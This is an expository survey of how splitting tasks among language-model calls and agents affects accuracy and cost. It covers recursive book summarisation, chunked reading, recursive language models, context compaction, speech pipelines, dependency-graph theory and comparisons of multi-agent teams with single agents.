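OpenAI built an early pipeline of this kind to help people supervise work they had no time to check. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise whole novels. The model's context window held 2,048 tokens, while the training books averaged more than 100,000 words.

A fixed rule, rather than the model, cut each book into chunks. The model summarised each chunk, aiming to make it five to ten times shorter. The program then joined neighbouring summaries, usually 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. Three rounds at that rate would shrink 100,000 words to between 100 and 800. Because a passage from the middle of a novel makes little sense alone, the model also received as many earlier summaries from the same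 level as would fit.

People trained the model one piece at a time. They wrote example summaries for it to imitate, then compared pairs of its summaries, and reinforcement learning taught it to write the kind they preferred. A person judging one piece had to read only the text that went into it, perhaps a few pages. Judging a summary of the whole book would have meant reading the book, which Wu and colleagues estimated would cost more than 50 times as much per data point. A reader who doubts a fact in the final summary can also trace it down the tree to the original passage.

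The researchers tested the models on the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too new to be in the training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the models' summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model matched human quality for about 5% of books, but on average its summaries were significantly worse than the human ones. Scores for whole books were lower than for any single step, since errors from every level ended up in the final text.

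Summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* show what went missing. The best human summary follows Obama from a high school in Hawaii through Harvard and marriage to the presidency, while the fully trained model's best summary begins with the 2008 election and then lists policies and events. Earlier, less trained versions could also keep a detail but lose its context. One of their summaries introduces a woman named Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining why she is in the book.

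Some of the losses seem to come from the division itself. A model that saw only one passage of *Pride and Prejudice* described a request for the heroine's hand as a proposal of marriage, though the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance. In a mystery, a detail in chapter two may matter only because of chapter thirty, so a model summarizing chapter two alone could leave it out. If resentment between two characters builds through dozens of small remarks, each remark is too minor for a chapter summary, so the theme never reaches the final summary.

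In 2021, nobody could measure the performance cost against a single-agent baseline, because no available model could read a novel in one context. Many models now can. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that *The Great Gatsby* has about 64,000 tokens and *War and Peace* about 753,000, both within the 1.05 million that GPT 5.6 Sol accepts. In *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026), researchers gave GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 the full text of books, up to about 600,000 tokens, in a single prompt.

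Summaries of summaries are still used for longer texts and smaller models, and they still contain errors. According to *Context-Aware Hierarchical Merging for Long Document Summarization* (2025), even the best models of the time did not produce faithful summaries this way. Its remedy is to give the model source passages again at each merge, for example by using the draft summary as a search query to find them. This restores some of what the earlier stage dropped, but the passages take up space that the summaries were meant to save.

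### Whole documents against chunks

In recent comparisons, splitting a document hurt accuracy most when the answer depended on facts from different places. *ChunkRank* (2026) compares Claude Haiku 4.5 reading each document whole with the same model reading it in chunks and keeping the first answer any chunk yields. When one passage contained the answer, the two methods scored about the same, at 35% against 36% on one question set and 57% against 59% on another. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from different places, whole reading scored 55.1% and chunks 34.6%. The HotpotQA documents averaged only 1,300 tokens, and the researchers deliberately cut them every 256 tokens, so the result shows the harm bad cuts can do but is weak evidence about long documents.

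Reading a whole document in one request can also work poorly when the document is long. *An Empirical Study of VLM Pipelines for Long-Document QA* (2026) covers models that read page images. On documents of 100 pages or more, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.204 when one request contained every page and 0.193 when separate calls read chunks and a last call merged their answers. With every page in one request, it had scored 0.444 on shorter documents. Splitting therefore neither caused the low scores on long documents nor fixed them. Searching for a handful of relevant pages worked better.

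In *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) separate these effects with a formula. Several worker calls each read a chunk and write a report, and a manager call combines the reports. The fraction of the ideal score that this system keeps is a product:

**fraction kept = task fidelity × aggregator fidelity × model fidelity**

| Factor | Score in the numerator | Score in the denominator |
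|---|---|---|
| Task fidelity | Perfect reports, best possible manager | Ideal answer |
| Aggregator fidelity | Perfect reports, actual manager | Perfect reports, best possible manager |
| Model fidelity | Actual reports, actual manager | Perfect reports, actual manager |

The intermediate scores cancel, so the equation holds by definition, but it is useful because each factor has a different fix. Suppose the ideal score is 1. With perfect reports, the best possible manager would score 0.8 and the actual manager 0.6, while the real system scores 0.45. The factors are then 0.8, 0.75 and 0.75. Better workers could raise the score to 0.6, and a better manager could raise it further, but the developer would have to split the input differently or allow fuller reports to get past 0.8.

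Xu and colleagues then prove that splitting outperforms a single model on long enough inputs under two conditions. The single model's loss, defined as the negative logarithm of the fraction it keeps, must grow faster than linearly with input length. The error each chunk adds to the split system, including error from combining the results, must stay below a fixed limit. The proof doesn't establish the length at which splitting starts to win. It shows only that the split system will lose less, and both could be doing badly by then.

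The tests used inputs of up to 128,000 tokens and models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. Splitting the input and reading it whole worked about equally well for looking up a value in a long list. Splitting worked better for finding the k-th largest or smallest number in a list, answering questions about a text and writing summaries. It worked worse for naming a masked character in a script, where the clues are spread throughout the dialogue. Newer models can probably read longer inputs whole before they start to fail, so these results can't show where splitting helps today.

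The number task also shows why workers need the right instructions. To find the second-smallest number in a list, each worker should return its two smallest numbers, and the manager can then always find the answer. In this study, a planning model derived that rule and wrote the workers' prompts. Finding the median is much harder. If three workers hold (1, 2, 9), (3, 4, 5) and (6, 7, 8) and each returns its median, the manager receives 2, 4 and 7 and picks 4, but the median of all nine numbers is 5. In general, no short report fixed in advance is enough to find the median. A manager that could send follow-up queries, such as how many numbers lie below 5, would soon find it.

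### Leaving the original within reach

Recursive language models make such follow-up questions possible. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the input as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the model's context. At first, the main model sees little more than the input's length and opening words. It writes code to search the text, split it, and call a model on any piece, perhaps thousands of times in a loop. The code saves the results in other variables, and the main model can return to the original text at any time.

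The table compares three ways of using GPT-5, which accepts 272,000 tokens. It gives scores out of 100, with the average cost in brackets.

| Task and input length in tokens | Whole input | Repeated summaries | Recursive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million) | 24.0 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($1.31) | 62.0 ($0.11) |
| Research across 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | 0 (too long) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 91.3 ($0.99) |
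| Label every entry in a list, then count (131,000) | 44.0 ($0.14) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 56.0 ($0.43) |
| Compare pairs of entries (32,000) | 0.1 ($0.16) | 0.1 ($0.13) | 58.0 ($0.33) |

In the last row, GPT-5 fails when it reads the whole input, even though the input would fit in its window eight times over. The comparison with summaries is less fair, because the much smaller GPT-5-nano wrote them. In the last two rows, the recursive version cost two to three times as much as reading the whole input, so some of its gain may come from the extra computation.

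Much of the benefit comes from keeping the original available. On the research task, a coding agent that could search the documents as files scored 94.0, slightly more than the recursive version. The same agent scored 4.8 on the pairs task, because that task requires the model to read nearly everything, which takes many separate calls.

Splitting a task further can lower scores. When sub-calls could make their own sub-calls, GPT-5's score on the pairs task rose to 76.0 with three levels, but the open model Qwen3-Coder's score on the labelling task fell from 48.0 to 26.0 with two levels. Qwen3-Coder had scored 36.0 by reading the whole list. It often wrote code with syntax errors, and each extra level gave it more chances to do so. In *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, deeper recursion led to redundant calls, broken output formats and very high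 token use.

The newest evidence for short contexts comes from Belcak and colleagues, who stored long documents as files and let Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.6 Sol read selected parts with search commands. Across seven sets of questions, Opus scored between 0.4 points lower and 40 points higher than when it received everything at once, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored 1 to 31 points higher.

The same researchers tested frequent compaction on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing software. Results ranged from a loss of 3.7 points to a gain of 5.6. FRAMES, whose questions combine facts from 2 to 15 Wikipedia articles, was the only test on which both models lost accuracy at every setting. Estimated costs fell by a factor of 2 to 9, but only assuming that providers charge less for short contexts. At list prices, GPT 5.6 Sol's FRAMES runs with the tightest limit cost about 31% more than its runs without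 compaction.

These agents lost little partly because they could reread the code and documents. Belcak and colleagues describe an agent with nothing to reread, which tosses coins and must later report the result of one particular toss. After enough compactions it will fail, unless the software keeps a searchable record of every message. Summaries also worked better as a brief for the remaining work than as an even-handed account of what had happened so far. The brief included the original task copied almost word for word, the current plan, and pointers to whatever the next steps needed.

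In the most extreme version, the model took one action, rewrote its summary and started again in a fresh context. Opus did at least as well this way as with its full history. GPT 5.6 Sol fell from 84.4% to 82.4% on software repairs and from 87.6% to 84.3% on command-line tasks, a difference of three tasks out of 89. A checker might accept that loss, because each step then passes on only its changes to files and a short text that a person can read. Weaker models may lose far more. With contexts capped at 16,000 tokens, four of five open models lost between 4 and 13 points on software repairs, and the fifth, Qwen 3 Coder Next, fell from 53.0% to 3.6%.

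### Speech turned into text

Voice assistants often use two models, a speech recogniser that writes a transcript and a language model that answers from it. The transcript loses tone of voice, hesitation and emphasis, along with any word the recogniser mishears. The alternative is one model that takes in the audio directly.

Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, measured the gap between a pipeline and a direct model on 1,500 spoken questions about written passages. The pipeline joined the speech recogniser Whisper to the language model Qwen2.5-7B. The direct model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, builds on the same language model. Scores range from 0 to 1 and measure overlap with the correct answer.

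| Question as received | Transcript, then language model | Direct audio | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original written text | 0.819 | not applicable | |
| Clean speech | 0.813 | 0.850 | 0.037 |
| Noise as loud as the speech | 0.761 | 0.814 | 0.053 |
| Loudest noise | 0.518 | 0.630 | 0.112 |

The first two rows show that transcribing clean speech lowered the pipeline's performance by only 0.006. The direct model outperformed the pipeline even when the pipeline had a perfect transcript, so most of the gap on clean speech must come from other differences between the two systems. The gap grew by about 0.075 with noise, and that increase is a better guide to the loss from transcription.

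One wrong character can change a question's meaning, as when a Korean transcript turned "the Qing dynasty" into "the first dynasty". The language model also receives the written passage, here about the Qing calendar, so it has some chance to recover the intended question. But on 1,206 transcripts with exactly one wrong character, the pipeline averaged only 0.647. As in the summary pipelines, a stronger second-stage model barely helped. Four language models of different sizes all kept roughly two thirds of their score at the loudest noise. Warning them that the question might contain transcription errors made almost no difference to the larger two and made the smaller two worse.

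For some tasks the transcript loses almost nothing. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) defines a task's "acoustic surplus" as I(A;Y) − I(T;Y), the information the audio gives about the right answer minus the information the transcript gives. If the surplus is close to zero, a pipeline and a direct model built on the same language model should behave alike. The next table shows percent accuracy for a Whisper pipeline and two direct models, all from before 2026.

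| Task | Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | Ultravox | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic of a news item | 85.0 | 83.3 | 83.6 |
| Positive or negative opinion | 88.5 | 85.3 | 89.7 |
| Common-sense question | 79.3 | 70.5 | 80.2 |
| Emotion in television dialogue | 51.8 | 39.8 | 51.9 |
| Sarcasm in television dialogue | 60.0 | 57.7 | 68.1 |

On the first three tasks, which can be answered from the words alone, the pipeline stayed within about a point of the better direct model or beat it. Ultravox contains a different language model from this pipeline, so Billa also compared it with a pipeline that used Ultravox's own language model. On news topics, when both were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 96% of the time. Tests of the inner workings of two direct models showed that a transcript forms inside them as they process the audio and that erasing it ruins their answers, which explains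 the agreement. For tasks that depend only on the words, a pipeline is about as accurate as a direct model and produces a transcript that a person can read.

Direct models should have an advantage on emotion and sarcasm, but the only clear lead was Gemini's 8 points on sarcasm. *Represented but Ignored* (2026) reports that four other audio models often register tone of voice correctly but underuse it when choosing an answer. The pipeline's loss on these tasks could therefore grow as direct models get better at using tone of voice.

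The two speech studies disagree about noise. Billa found that when background voices were as loud as the speaker, the Whisper pipeline lost 2.6 points on judging opinions and Gemini lost 10.2, which turned Gemini's 2-point lead into a 5.6-point deficit. Jung and Choi found the reverse, but they tested only one direct model and used questions where a single misheard name can change the answer. A garbled transcript may still show whether a review is favourable, even when it no longer shows which dynasty the speaker asked about.

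## How dependencies between steps decide where a task can be cut

When splitting lowered accuracy in the experiments described so far, it was usually because one piece needed a fact from elsewhere in the task. The loss should therefore depend on where the task is cut. Researchers studying organisations and software worked this out decades before anyone divided work between language models, and AI agent researchers now make the same point using a graph of the steps in a task.

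### Rooms, cubicles and program modules

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) calls a system nearly decomposable if interactions are strong within its parts but weak between them. Simon's example is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between its rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within each room reach almost the same temperature after a few hours, but the rooms still differ. From then on, one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building. After several days, the building's temperature is uniform. In the short run each room changes almost independently of the others, and in the long run it is affected only by their average temperatures.

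A nearly decomposable task could go to several workers who exchange only short results. Simon thought very few of the systems one could imagine are nearly decomposable, but that such systems are common in nature. The tasks people give to AI systems may or may not be nearly decomposable.

Simon also showed how much work a good division can save. A safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, has 100¹⁰ combinations, so a thief trying them blindly would need about fifty billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can set the dials one by one, in about 500 attempts. Each click checks one piece of the task without any information about the others.

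*Artificial Organisations* (2026) applies Simon's work to language models. It compares a model's limited context to the limited attention of people in organisations, and concludes that developers should seek reliability in how they route information between agents rather than in how they train each one.

David Parnas's *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972) divides one small program in two ways. The program reads lines of text, produces every version of each line you can get by repeatedly moving the first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. "Red brick house", for example, also appears as "brick house red" and "house red brick".

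One version divided the program by the order of processing, with separate modules for reading, shifting, sorting and printing. In the other, each module hid a design decision from the rest. For instance, only one module contained the code for how the text was stored, and the others called it whenever they needed a character. If the programmers later decided not to keep every line in memory, they would have to change every module in the first version but only one in the second. Teams could also start work sooner on the second version, because they only had to agree on the names and inputs of a few functions, whereas the first required them to jointly design the tables that all the modules shared.

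Parnas concluded that programmers should not divide a program by the order in which things happen. Many AI pipelines do this, with separate stages to plan, write and test, so each stage depends on whatever the earlier ones assumed. Parnas warned that a better division could run more slowly, because its modules call each other constantly, and he suggested a tool to merge the modules' code when building the program. Merging doesn't help with separate model calls, because it puts all the text back into one context.

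A division can also be too fine. In *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems*, Ethiraj and Levinthal (2004) simulated the development of complex products and found that having too many modules was worse than having too few. Designs with too few modules improved slowly and could settle early on an inferior version, but designs with too many could cycle through changes without improving at all.

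### A task as a graph of steps

Yuan and colleagues, whose experiments supplied a baseline earlier, turn these ideas into a definition for AI agents. They describe an agent's run as a series of steps, each consisting of what the agent observed and what it did. A step *t* depends on an earlier step *i* if deleting *i* from the agent's history would make the action at *t* significantly less valuable:

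**Q(action at *t*, history without *i*) < Q(action at *t*, full history) − δ**

Here Q is the expected final result of taking that action, and δ is a threshold that filters out small effects. Drawing an arrow from each step to the later steps that depend on it produces a graph of the run. A bridge edge is an arrow whose removal splits the graph into two unconnected parts.

Suppose an agent has to find the cheapest supplier of a machine part and then write to that supplier asking for a catalogue. The search may take thirty steps, but the letter needs only the supplier's name, so the arrow that carries the name is a bridge edge. A second agent that knows nothing else about the search could write the letter. If the letter also has to explain why the other suppliers were unsuitable, it depends on many steps of the search, and none of the arrows from those steps to the letter is a bridge edge.

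Cutting a run at all its bridge edges produces pieces that form a tree, with one link between any two neighbouring pieces. Each piece can then go to its own agent.

### How much context a cut saves

A model rereads its whole context every time it takes a step, so a long run pays for its early steps again and again. Yuan and colleagues calculate the context cost of a piece by counting how often each step is reread:

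**C = Σ c(*i*) × (steps after *i* in the same piece) + Σ c(*p*) × (steps from *q* to the end of the piece)**

In this formula, *c* is the size of a step. The first sum covers the piece's own steps. The second covers every dependency that enters from outside, where *p* is the outside step and *q* is the step that first needs it.

In a run of ten steps, each of size 1, a model working in a single context rereads the first step nine times, the second eight times, and so on, for a total of 45. Two separate halves require 10 each, or 20 together. If the second half needs a step from the first half from its start, that step stays in its context for all five steps and adds 5. The total is 25 if one step has to cross and 45 if all five do, in which case splitting saves nothing. A step needed only at the very end would add just 1, so fetching information when it is needed adds less rereading than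 handing everything over at the beginning.

Yuan and colleagues prove that a cut at a bridge edge never raises this cost. The single step that crosses would have stayed in the shared context for at least as long, so carrying it into the second piece adds nothing. But a cut can lower the cost without being at a bridge. If two steps cross, the cost of the halves is 30, still much less than 45, yet neither arrow is a bridge, because removing one leaves the other connecting the halves. This cut would still fit Simon's description of weak but non-zero interactions between parts.

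The formula also applies one price to all context, but providers store text that a model has already processed and charge little to reread it. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (Park, Yu et al., 2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 5.5 of $5.50 per million tokens to add new text to the store and $0.22 to reread it, so adding text costs 25 times as much as rereading it. When a step's text is carried into a new context, it has to be added again at the higher price. The table applies these prices to the ten-step run.

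| How the ten steps run | Context cost by the formula | Cost if adding text costs 25 and rereading costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One context | 45 | 261 |
| Two halves, nothing crosses | 20 | 212 |
| Two halves, one step crosses | 25 | 241 |
| Two halves, two steps cross | 30 | 270 |
| Two halves, five steps cross | 45 | 357 |

At these prices, the saving disappears once two steps cross the cut. In longer runs, more steps can cross before this happens because rereading makes up more of the cost. In a run of 100 steps cut in half, about 34 of the first 50 could cross before the saving disappeared. Neither calculation includes the instructions each new agent must read or the effort of writing the handover.

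### Which tasks did better in pieces

Yuan and colleagues compared a single agent with several multi-agent methods on four benchmarks. Terminal Bench 2.1 consists of command-line tasks. In NL2Repo, the agent builds a whole software library from a written specification and is scored by the share of tests its code passes. Deep Research Bench II grades research reports against points taken from experts' reports, and AgentIF-OneDay covers everyday requests that may involve files, images or research.

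Three of the methods, TDAG, DynTaskMAS and Graph-of-Agents, are existing designs that do not look for bridge edges. DynTaskMAS arranges subtasks in a graph and runs them in parallel where possible. Graph-of-Agents has several agents answer and then refine each other's responses. The researchers designed the fourth, SAIGE. At each step, its agent estimates which later work will depend on that step, and starts a subagent only if it expects to find a bridge edge there. Subagents look up each other's results when they need them.

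| Tasks | Model | One agent | TDAG | DynTaskMAS | Graph-of-Agents | SAIGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command line | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 76.7 | 71.5 | 68.3 | 67.5 | 75.5 |
| Command line | GPT-5.6 Luna | 77.1 | 73.1 | 71.9 | 69.1 | 75.1 |
| Building a library | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48.7 | 47.4 | 44.2 | 41.0 | 49.2 |
| Building a library | GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 51.2 | 52.3 | 45.4 | 53.3 |
| Research reports | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 51.5 | 54.4 | 53.4 | 48.4 | 55.2 |
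| Research reports | GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.8 | 54.2 | 54.1 | 50.9 | 55.7 |
| Everyday requests | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.6 | 59.9 | 65.9 | 52.7 | 71.8 |
| Everyday requests | GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.3 | 66.6 | 67.2 | 62.8 | 74.4 |

On the two sets of coding tasks, the three existing methods scored below the single agent in all twelve comparisons, by 1.4 to 9.2 points. On research reports and everyday requests, they scored above the single agent in nine of twelve. The three exceptions all come from Graph-of-Agents, which pools several agents' answers more than it divides the work.

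SAIGE roughly matched the single agent on the coding tasks and outscored every other method on the rest. Its clearest gain was 18 points on everyday requests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, where it used slightly fewer input tokens than the single agent (185 million against 189 million) but more output tokens. The gains on research reports are smaller and harder to interpret. For example, TDAG gained 2.9 points but used 39% more input tokens and three times as many output tokens, so it might not have scored higher at a matched budget.

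To explain the pattern, Yuan and colleagues traced which earlier steps each step needed in two single-agent runs, one from the command-line tasks and one from the everyday requests. Many steps in the command-line run depended on results from far back, while most steps in the everyday run depended only on those just before them. The everyday run resembles Simon's building, where interactions are strong inside each room. Two runs are a small sample, and the researchers chose them as representative.

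The agents' failures fit this explanation. On the coding tasks, multi-agent systems got stuck more often, with agents waiting on each other. On the other tasks, the single agent more often stopped too early, having lost track of the remaining work as its context filled up.

#### Large programs divide better than small repairs

Code is not always hard to divide, though. In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial coding agents on 354 tasks, once with subagents allowed and once without. On 26 of the library-building tasks, allowing subagents raised the number of fully working libraries from 9 to 15 for Codex and from 15 to 17 for Claude Code, but lowered it from 15 to 12 for Kimi Code. On 100 repairs of single bugs, Codex solved 71 either way, while allowing subagents lowered the number solved from 83 to 59 for Claude Code and from 77 to 59 for Kimi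 Code.

The benefit of subagents seems to grow with the size of the program. Averaged over the three agents, allowing subagents lowered the share of tests passed by 8.3 points on the long tasks with the smallest programs and raised it by 4.3 points on those with the largest. A large program probably contains more parts that depend little on each other, while fixing a single bug may not be divisible. But the agents used 1.4 to 3.3 times as many tokens with subagents, so extra computation could account for some of the gains.

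Li and colleagues also read all 1,062 runs with subagents enabled and recorded 804 coordination failures. In 213 of them, agents wrote to the same files at the same time, often overwriting each other's work. Only 23 involved a subagent that had received incomplete instructions. Yuan and colleagues define a dependency in terms of information missing from an agent's history, so their definition can miss this kind of interference. Two subtasks may need nothing from each other's histories and still conflict because both change the same file.

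Even a sensible division can fail for lack of time. In one run, Kimi Code had to rebuild seqtk, a command-line program for processing biological sequences. It first wrote the code that all the commands shared, then assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, giving each subagent the same description of the shared code. The main agent waited for all of them to finish, expecting this to take up to two hours, but the task had a 40-minute limit. The main agent never combined or tested the results, and the program passed 92 of 440 tests.

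### Too many pieces and false boundaries

Yuan and colleagues varied the maximum number of agents in SAIGE, using DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Maximum agents | Everyday requests: score | Everyday requests: input tokens | Research reports: score | Research reports: input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.6 | 189 million | 51.5 | 2,805 million |
| 2 | 62.5 | 165 million | 51.2 | 2,578 million |
| 3 | 69.3 | 172 million | 55.0 | 2,694 million |
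| 4 | 71.8 | 185 million | 55.2 | 2,745 million |
| 5 | 67.3 | 239 million | 52.9 | 3,913 million |
| 6 | 64.0 | 352 million | 53.7 | 6,312 million |

The system did best with four agents on both sets of tasks. The everyday requests had 2.82 bridge edges on average, and cutting at all of them would give between three and four pieces, so the best number of agents is about what the theory predicts. With six agents instead of four, the system used nearly twice as many tokens on these requests and scored almost 8 points lower.

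Letting subagents create their own subagents also lowered scores. With at most four agents, the score on everyday requests fell from 71.8 to 66.4 when subagents could delegate once more, and to 63.2 with a further level. On research reports, it fell from 55.2 to 54.9 and then to 52.2. Like the weaker model in the previous section's recursive experiments, these agents lost accuracy when the task was divided more deeply than it needed to be.

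The researchers also compared the agents' cuts with the bridge edges they had marked on the everyday requests. Avoiding cuts where there was no real boundary predicted a run's score per token better than finding all the real boundaries did. An agent that misses a boundary carries some unnecessary text in its context, whereas after a false cut, a subagent may wait for information that never arrives. The result matches the asymmetry in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation and suggests leaving two steps together when in doubt.

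A bad division stopped progress on one command-line task, which was to compile the game *Doom* to run on a simulated MIPS processor written in JavaScript. The right compiler settings depended on the memory layout, which was set by the simulator's code. The system divided the task without accounting for this dependency. One agent configured the compiler without knowing the layout and kept adjusting settings that were not the problem, while another repeatedly rebuilt the game, ran it and waited for it to work. Neither had the information needed to solve the problem. With the layout in its context, the first agent could have chosen suitable settings before the first build.

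### What it costs to keep everything together

Leaving a task whole also has drawbacks, and two studies from late 2026 measure them. In Park and colleagues' records of agent sessions, rereading existing context accounted for up to 73% of the total monetary cost, and the share grew with session length. Most of that text was no longer useful. On average, agents later referred to only 27% of the text their tools had returned.

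The researchers then had GPT-6 Luna label, for every step in their benchmark runs, which earlier steps it depended on. Short runs were close to a single chain of steps. Runs with more than 100,000 tokens of context averaged 2.7 independent lines of work at a time, such as several error messages that the agent investigated in turn. The researchers recalculated the cost of each run as if every line of work had carried only the context it needed. This would have reduced input tokens by 8% and cost by 2% in the shortest runs, and input tokens by 33% and cost by 30% in the longest.

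These estimates come from finished runs and assume that the labels are right and that the agent would have done the same things with less text to read. A working version saved much less. It groups consecutive steps into presumed subtasks by type, such as searching, editing or testing, and replaces older subtasks with short extracts. Tested on its own on 100 coding tasks with GPT-6 Luna, it cut rereading by 25%, but the extracts were new text that had to be stored, so the total cost fell by only about 6%. The benchmark runs were also shorter than real sessions, where there is more to save.

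Sharing a context can also reduce accuracy. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts when asked each one separately, and put several of them into one prompt. The questions were unrelated, so there were no dependencies between them. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 5's accuracy fell by about 7 points when it answered ten at once, and most open models' accuracy fell further.

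The models reasoned less about each question when a prompt contained several, even though most responses used less than a quarter of the context window. With *k* questions in a prompt, the open models' reasoning on each one shrank to roughly *k*ᵐ of its length when the question was asked alone, with a median *m* of −0.54. For ten questions, that is about 29%.

When questions were grouped, the reasoning spent on each shrank by about the same proportion, whether the question needed a lot or a little. Easy questions had been getting more reasoning than they needed, and accuracy did not fall on sets of short factual questions. Questions that needed long reasoning failed much more often. Each model tended to fail on the same questions whatever the size of the group, but those questions mostly differed from model to model.

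Splitting therefore improves accuracy when a task contains several demanding, independent parts, but it doesn't save computation, because the model again reasons fully about each part. Output is also expensive. At the Opus 5.5 prices above, it costs $22 per million tokens, a hundred times as much as rereading. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues reduced this cost by grouping the easy questions and leaving the fragile ones in small groups or alone. Across seven sets of questions, this used 43% fewer tokens than answering every question separately, with no loss of accuracy on average.

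The strongest model, Opus 5, lost little accuracy outside the hardest conditions. When it answered all the science questions in groups of six, including those it didn't reliably solve alone, its accuracy fell by only 0.9 points. The researchers suggest that agents should hand steps requiring long reasoning to subagents with a fresh context, but their experiments used only unrelated questions of the same type, not tasks whose steps depend on each other. When steps do depend on each other, isolating them can lower accuracy by about four points, as the experiments with separate subquestions showed.

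### Finding the dependencies before the work is done

The main weakness of the bridge-edge theory is that the dependency graph exists only after the agent has finished. The proof that cutting saves context assumes a complete run with known dependencies, but an orchestrator has to choose the cuts before most of the steps have happened. Even after the run, nobody can directly measure what an action would have been worth without one earlier step, so people or models have to judge it. The graph also describes only one run of the task, and an agent that solved the same problem in a different order might produce different dependencies.

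On everyday requests with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, SAIGE's bridge-edge predictions had an F1 score of 0.66, where 1 means finding every boundary with no false cuts. TDAG did about as well on this measure but made more false cuts.

A system can guess the whole dependency graph at the start. In *AdaptOrch* (2026), a model lists the subtasks, what each needs from the others, and whether each link is weak, strong or critical. The system then chooses which subtasks to run in parallel, and revises its estimates of the links if it can't combine the results. To test whether waiting helped, Yuan and colleagues compared SAIGE with a version that fixed the graph before starting. The fixed version scored almost the same on research reports, which have fairly similar structures (55.0 against 55.2), but lower on the more varied everyday requests (68.9 against 71.8).

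Some tasks consist of explicit constraints, so their dependencies are known in advance. *An Approach for Systematic Decomposition of Complex LLM Tasks* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant arranging separate meetings for Alice with Bob and with Charlie. Alice and Charlie are both free in the morning and the afternoon, but Bob is free only in the afternoon. If the assistant books Charlie for the afternoon first, there is no time left for Bob. The constraints show, before anything is booked, that the two meetings are linked through Alice's calendar.

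The method draws a graph of the unknowns, such as who is where at what time, and links any two that appear in the same constraint. It then sorts the unknowns into overlapping groups so that every constraint lies inside some group, and any unknown that belongs to several groups links those groups. If each group has a valid solution and the groups agree on the unknowns they share, the solutions combine into a valid answer to the whole problem. Treewidth, which is the size of the largest group in the best possible arrangement minus one, measures how well a problem divides. If the unknowns form a simple chain, the treewidth is 1. If every unknown is tied to every other, the only arrangement is one group containing everything. Unlike a bridge edge, treewidth allows for several links between the pieces and measures how much harder they make the problem.

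Zhou and colleagues tested the method on logic puzzles written as stories. When the model worked on a violated constraint, it saw only the constraints from the same group, while in the baseline it saw all of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 58.1% of the puzzles this way, up from 49.3%, and Llama 3 70B went from 21.5% to 36.5%. Both models are old, and stronger ones may gain less.

The method also needs the constraints written out completely. Zhou and colleagues point out that practical problems are often too ambiguous for that, or depend on context that is hard to state precisely. An ordinary constraint solver could have solved their puzzles without a language model.

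## Teams of agents compared with one agent on the same budget

A team of agents can do worse than a single agent even when the task has a natural place to split, such as a bridge edge. A single agent uses its whole budget on the task and keeps what it learns in one context. A team has to divide the same budget among its members and use part of it on messages, which carry only some of what each member knows. Members can then act on different understandings of the situation, and if nobody checks a member's work, its mistakes end up in the final answer.

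### One agent against four kinds of team

Researchers at Google and MIT ran the most comprehensive controlled comparison so far. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The latest version, which appeared in a journal in 2026 as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, covers 260 configurations. Each is a combination of a model, one of six benchmarks, and either a single agent or one of four kinds of team:

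- In an independent team, agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator hands out subtasks over several rounds, checks the results and combines them.
- In a decentralised team, all the agents exchange messages in rounds of debate until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message each other.

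The table gives the single agent's success rate and the change for two of the teams, relative to that rate.

| Tasks | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
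| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |

The 81% gain on financial analysis is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, or 28 points, and the 70% loss in Minecraft is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%, or 40 points. The other two kinds of team also did worse than the single agent in Minecraft, by 39% and 42%. The average change across all the benchmarks and team designs was −0.3%, so whether a team beats a single agent depends almost entirely on the task.

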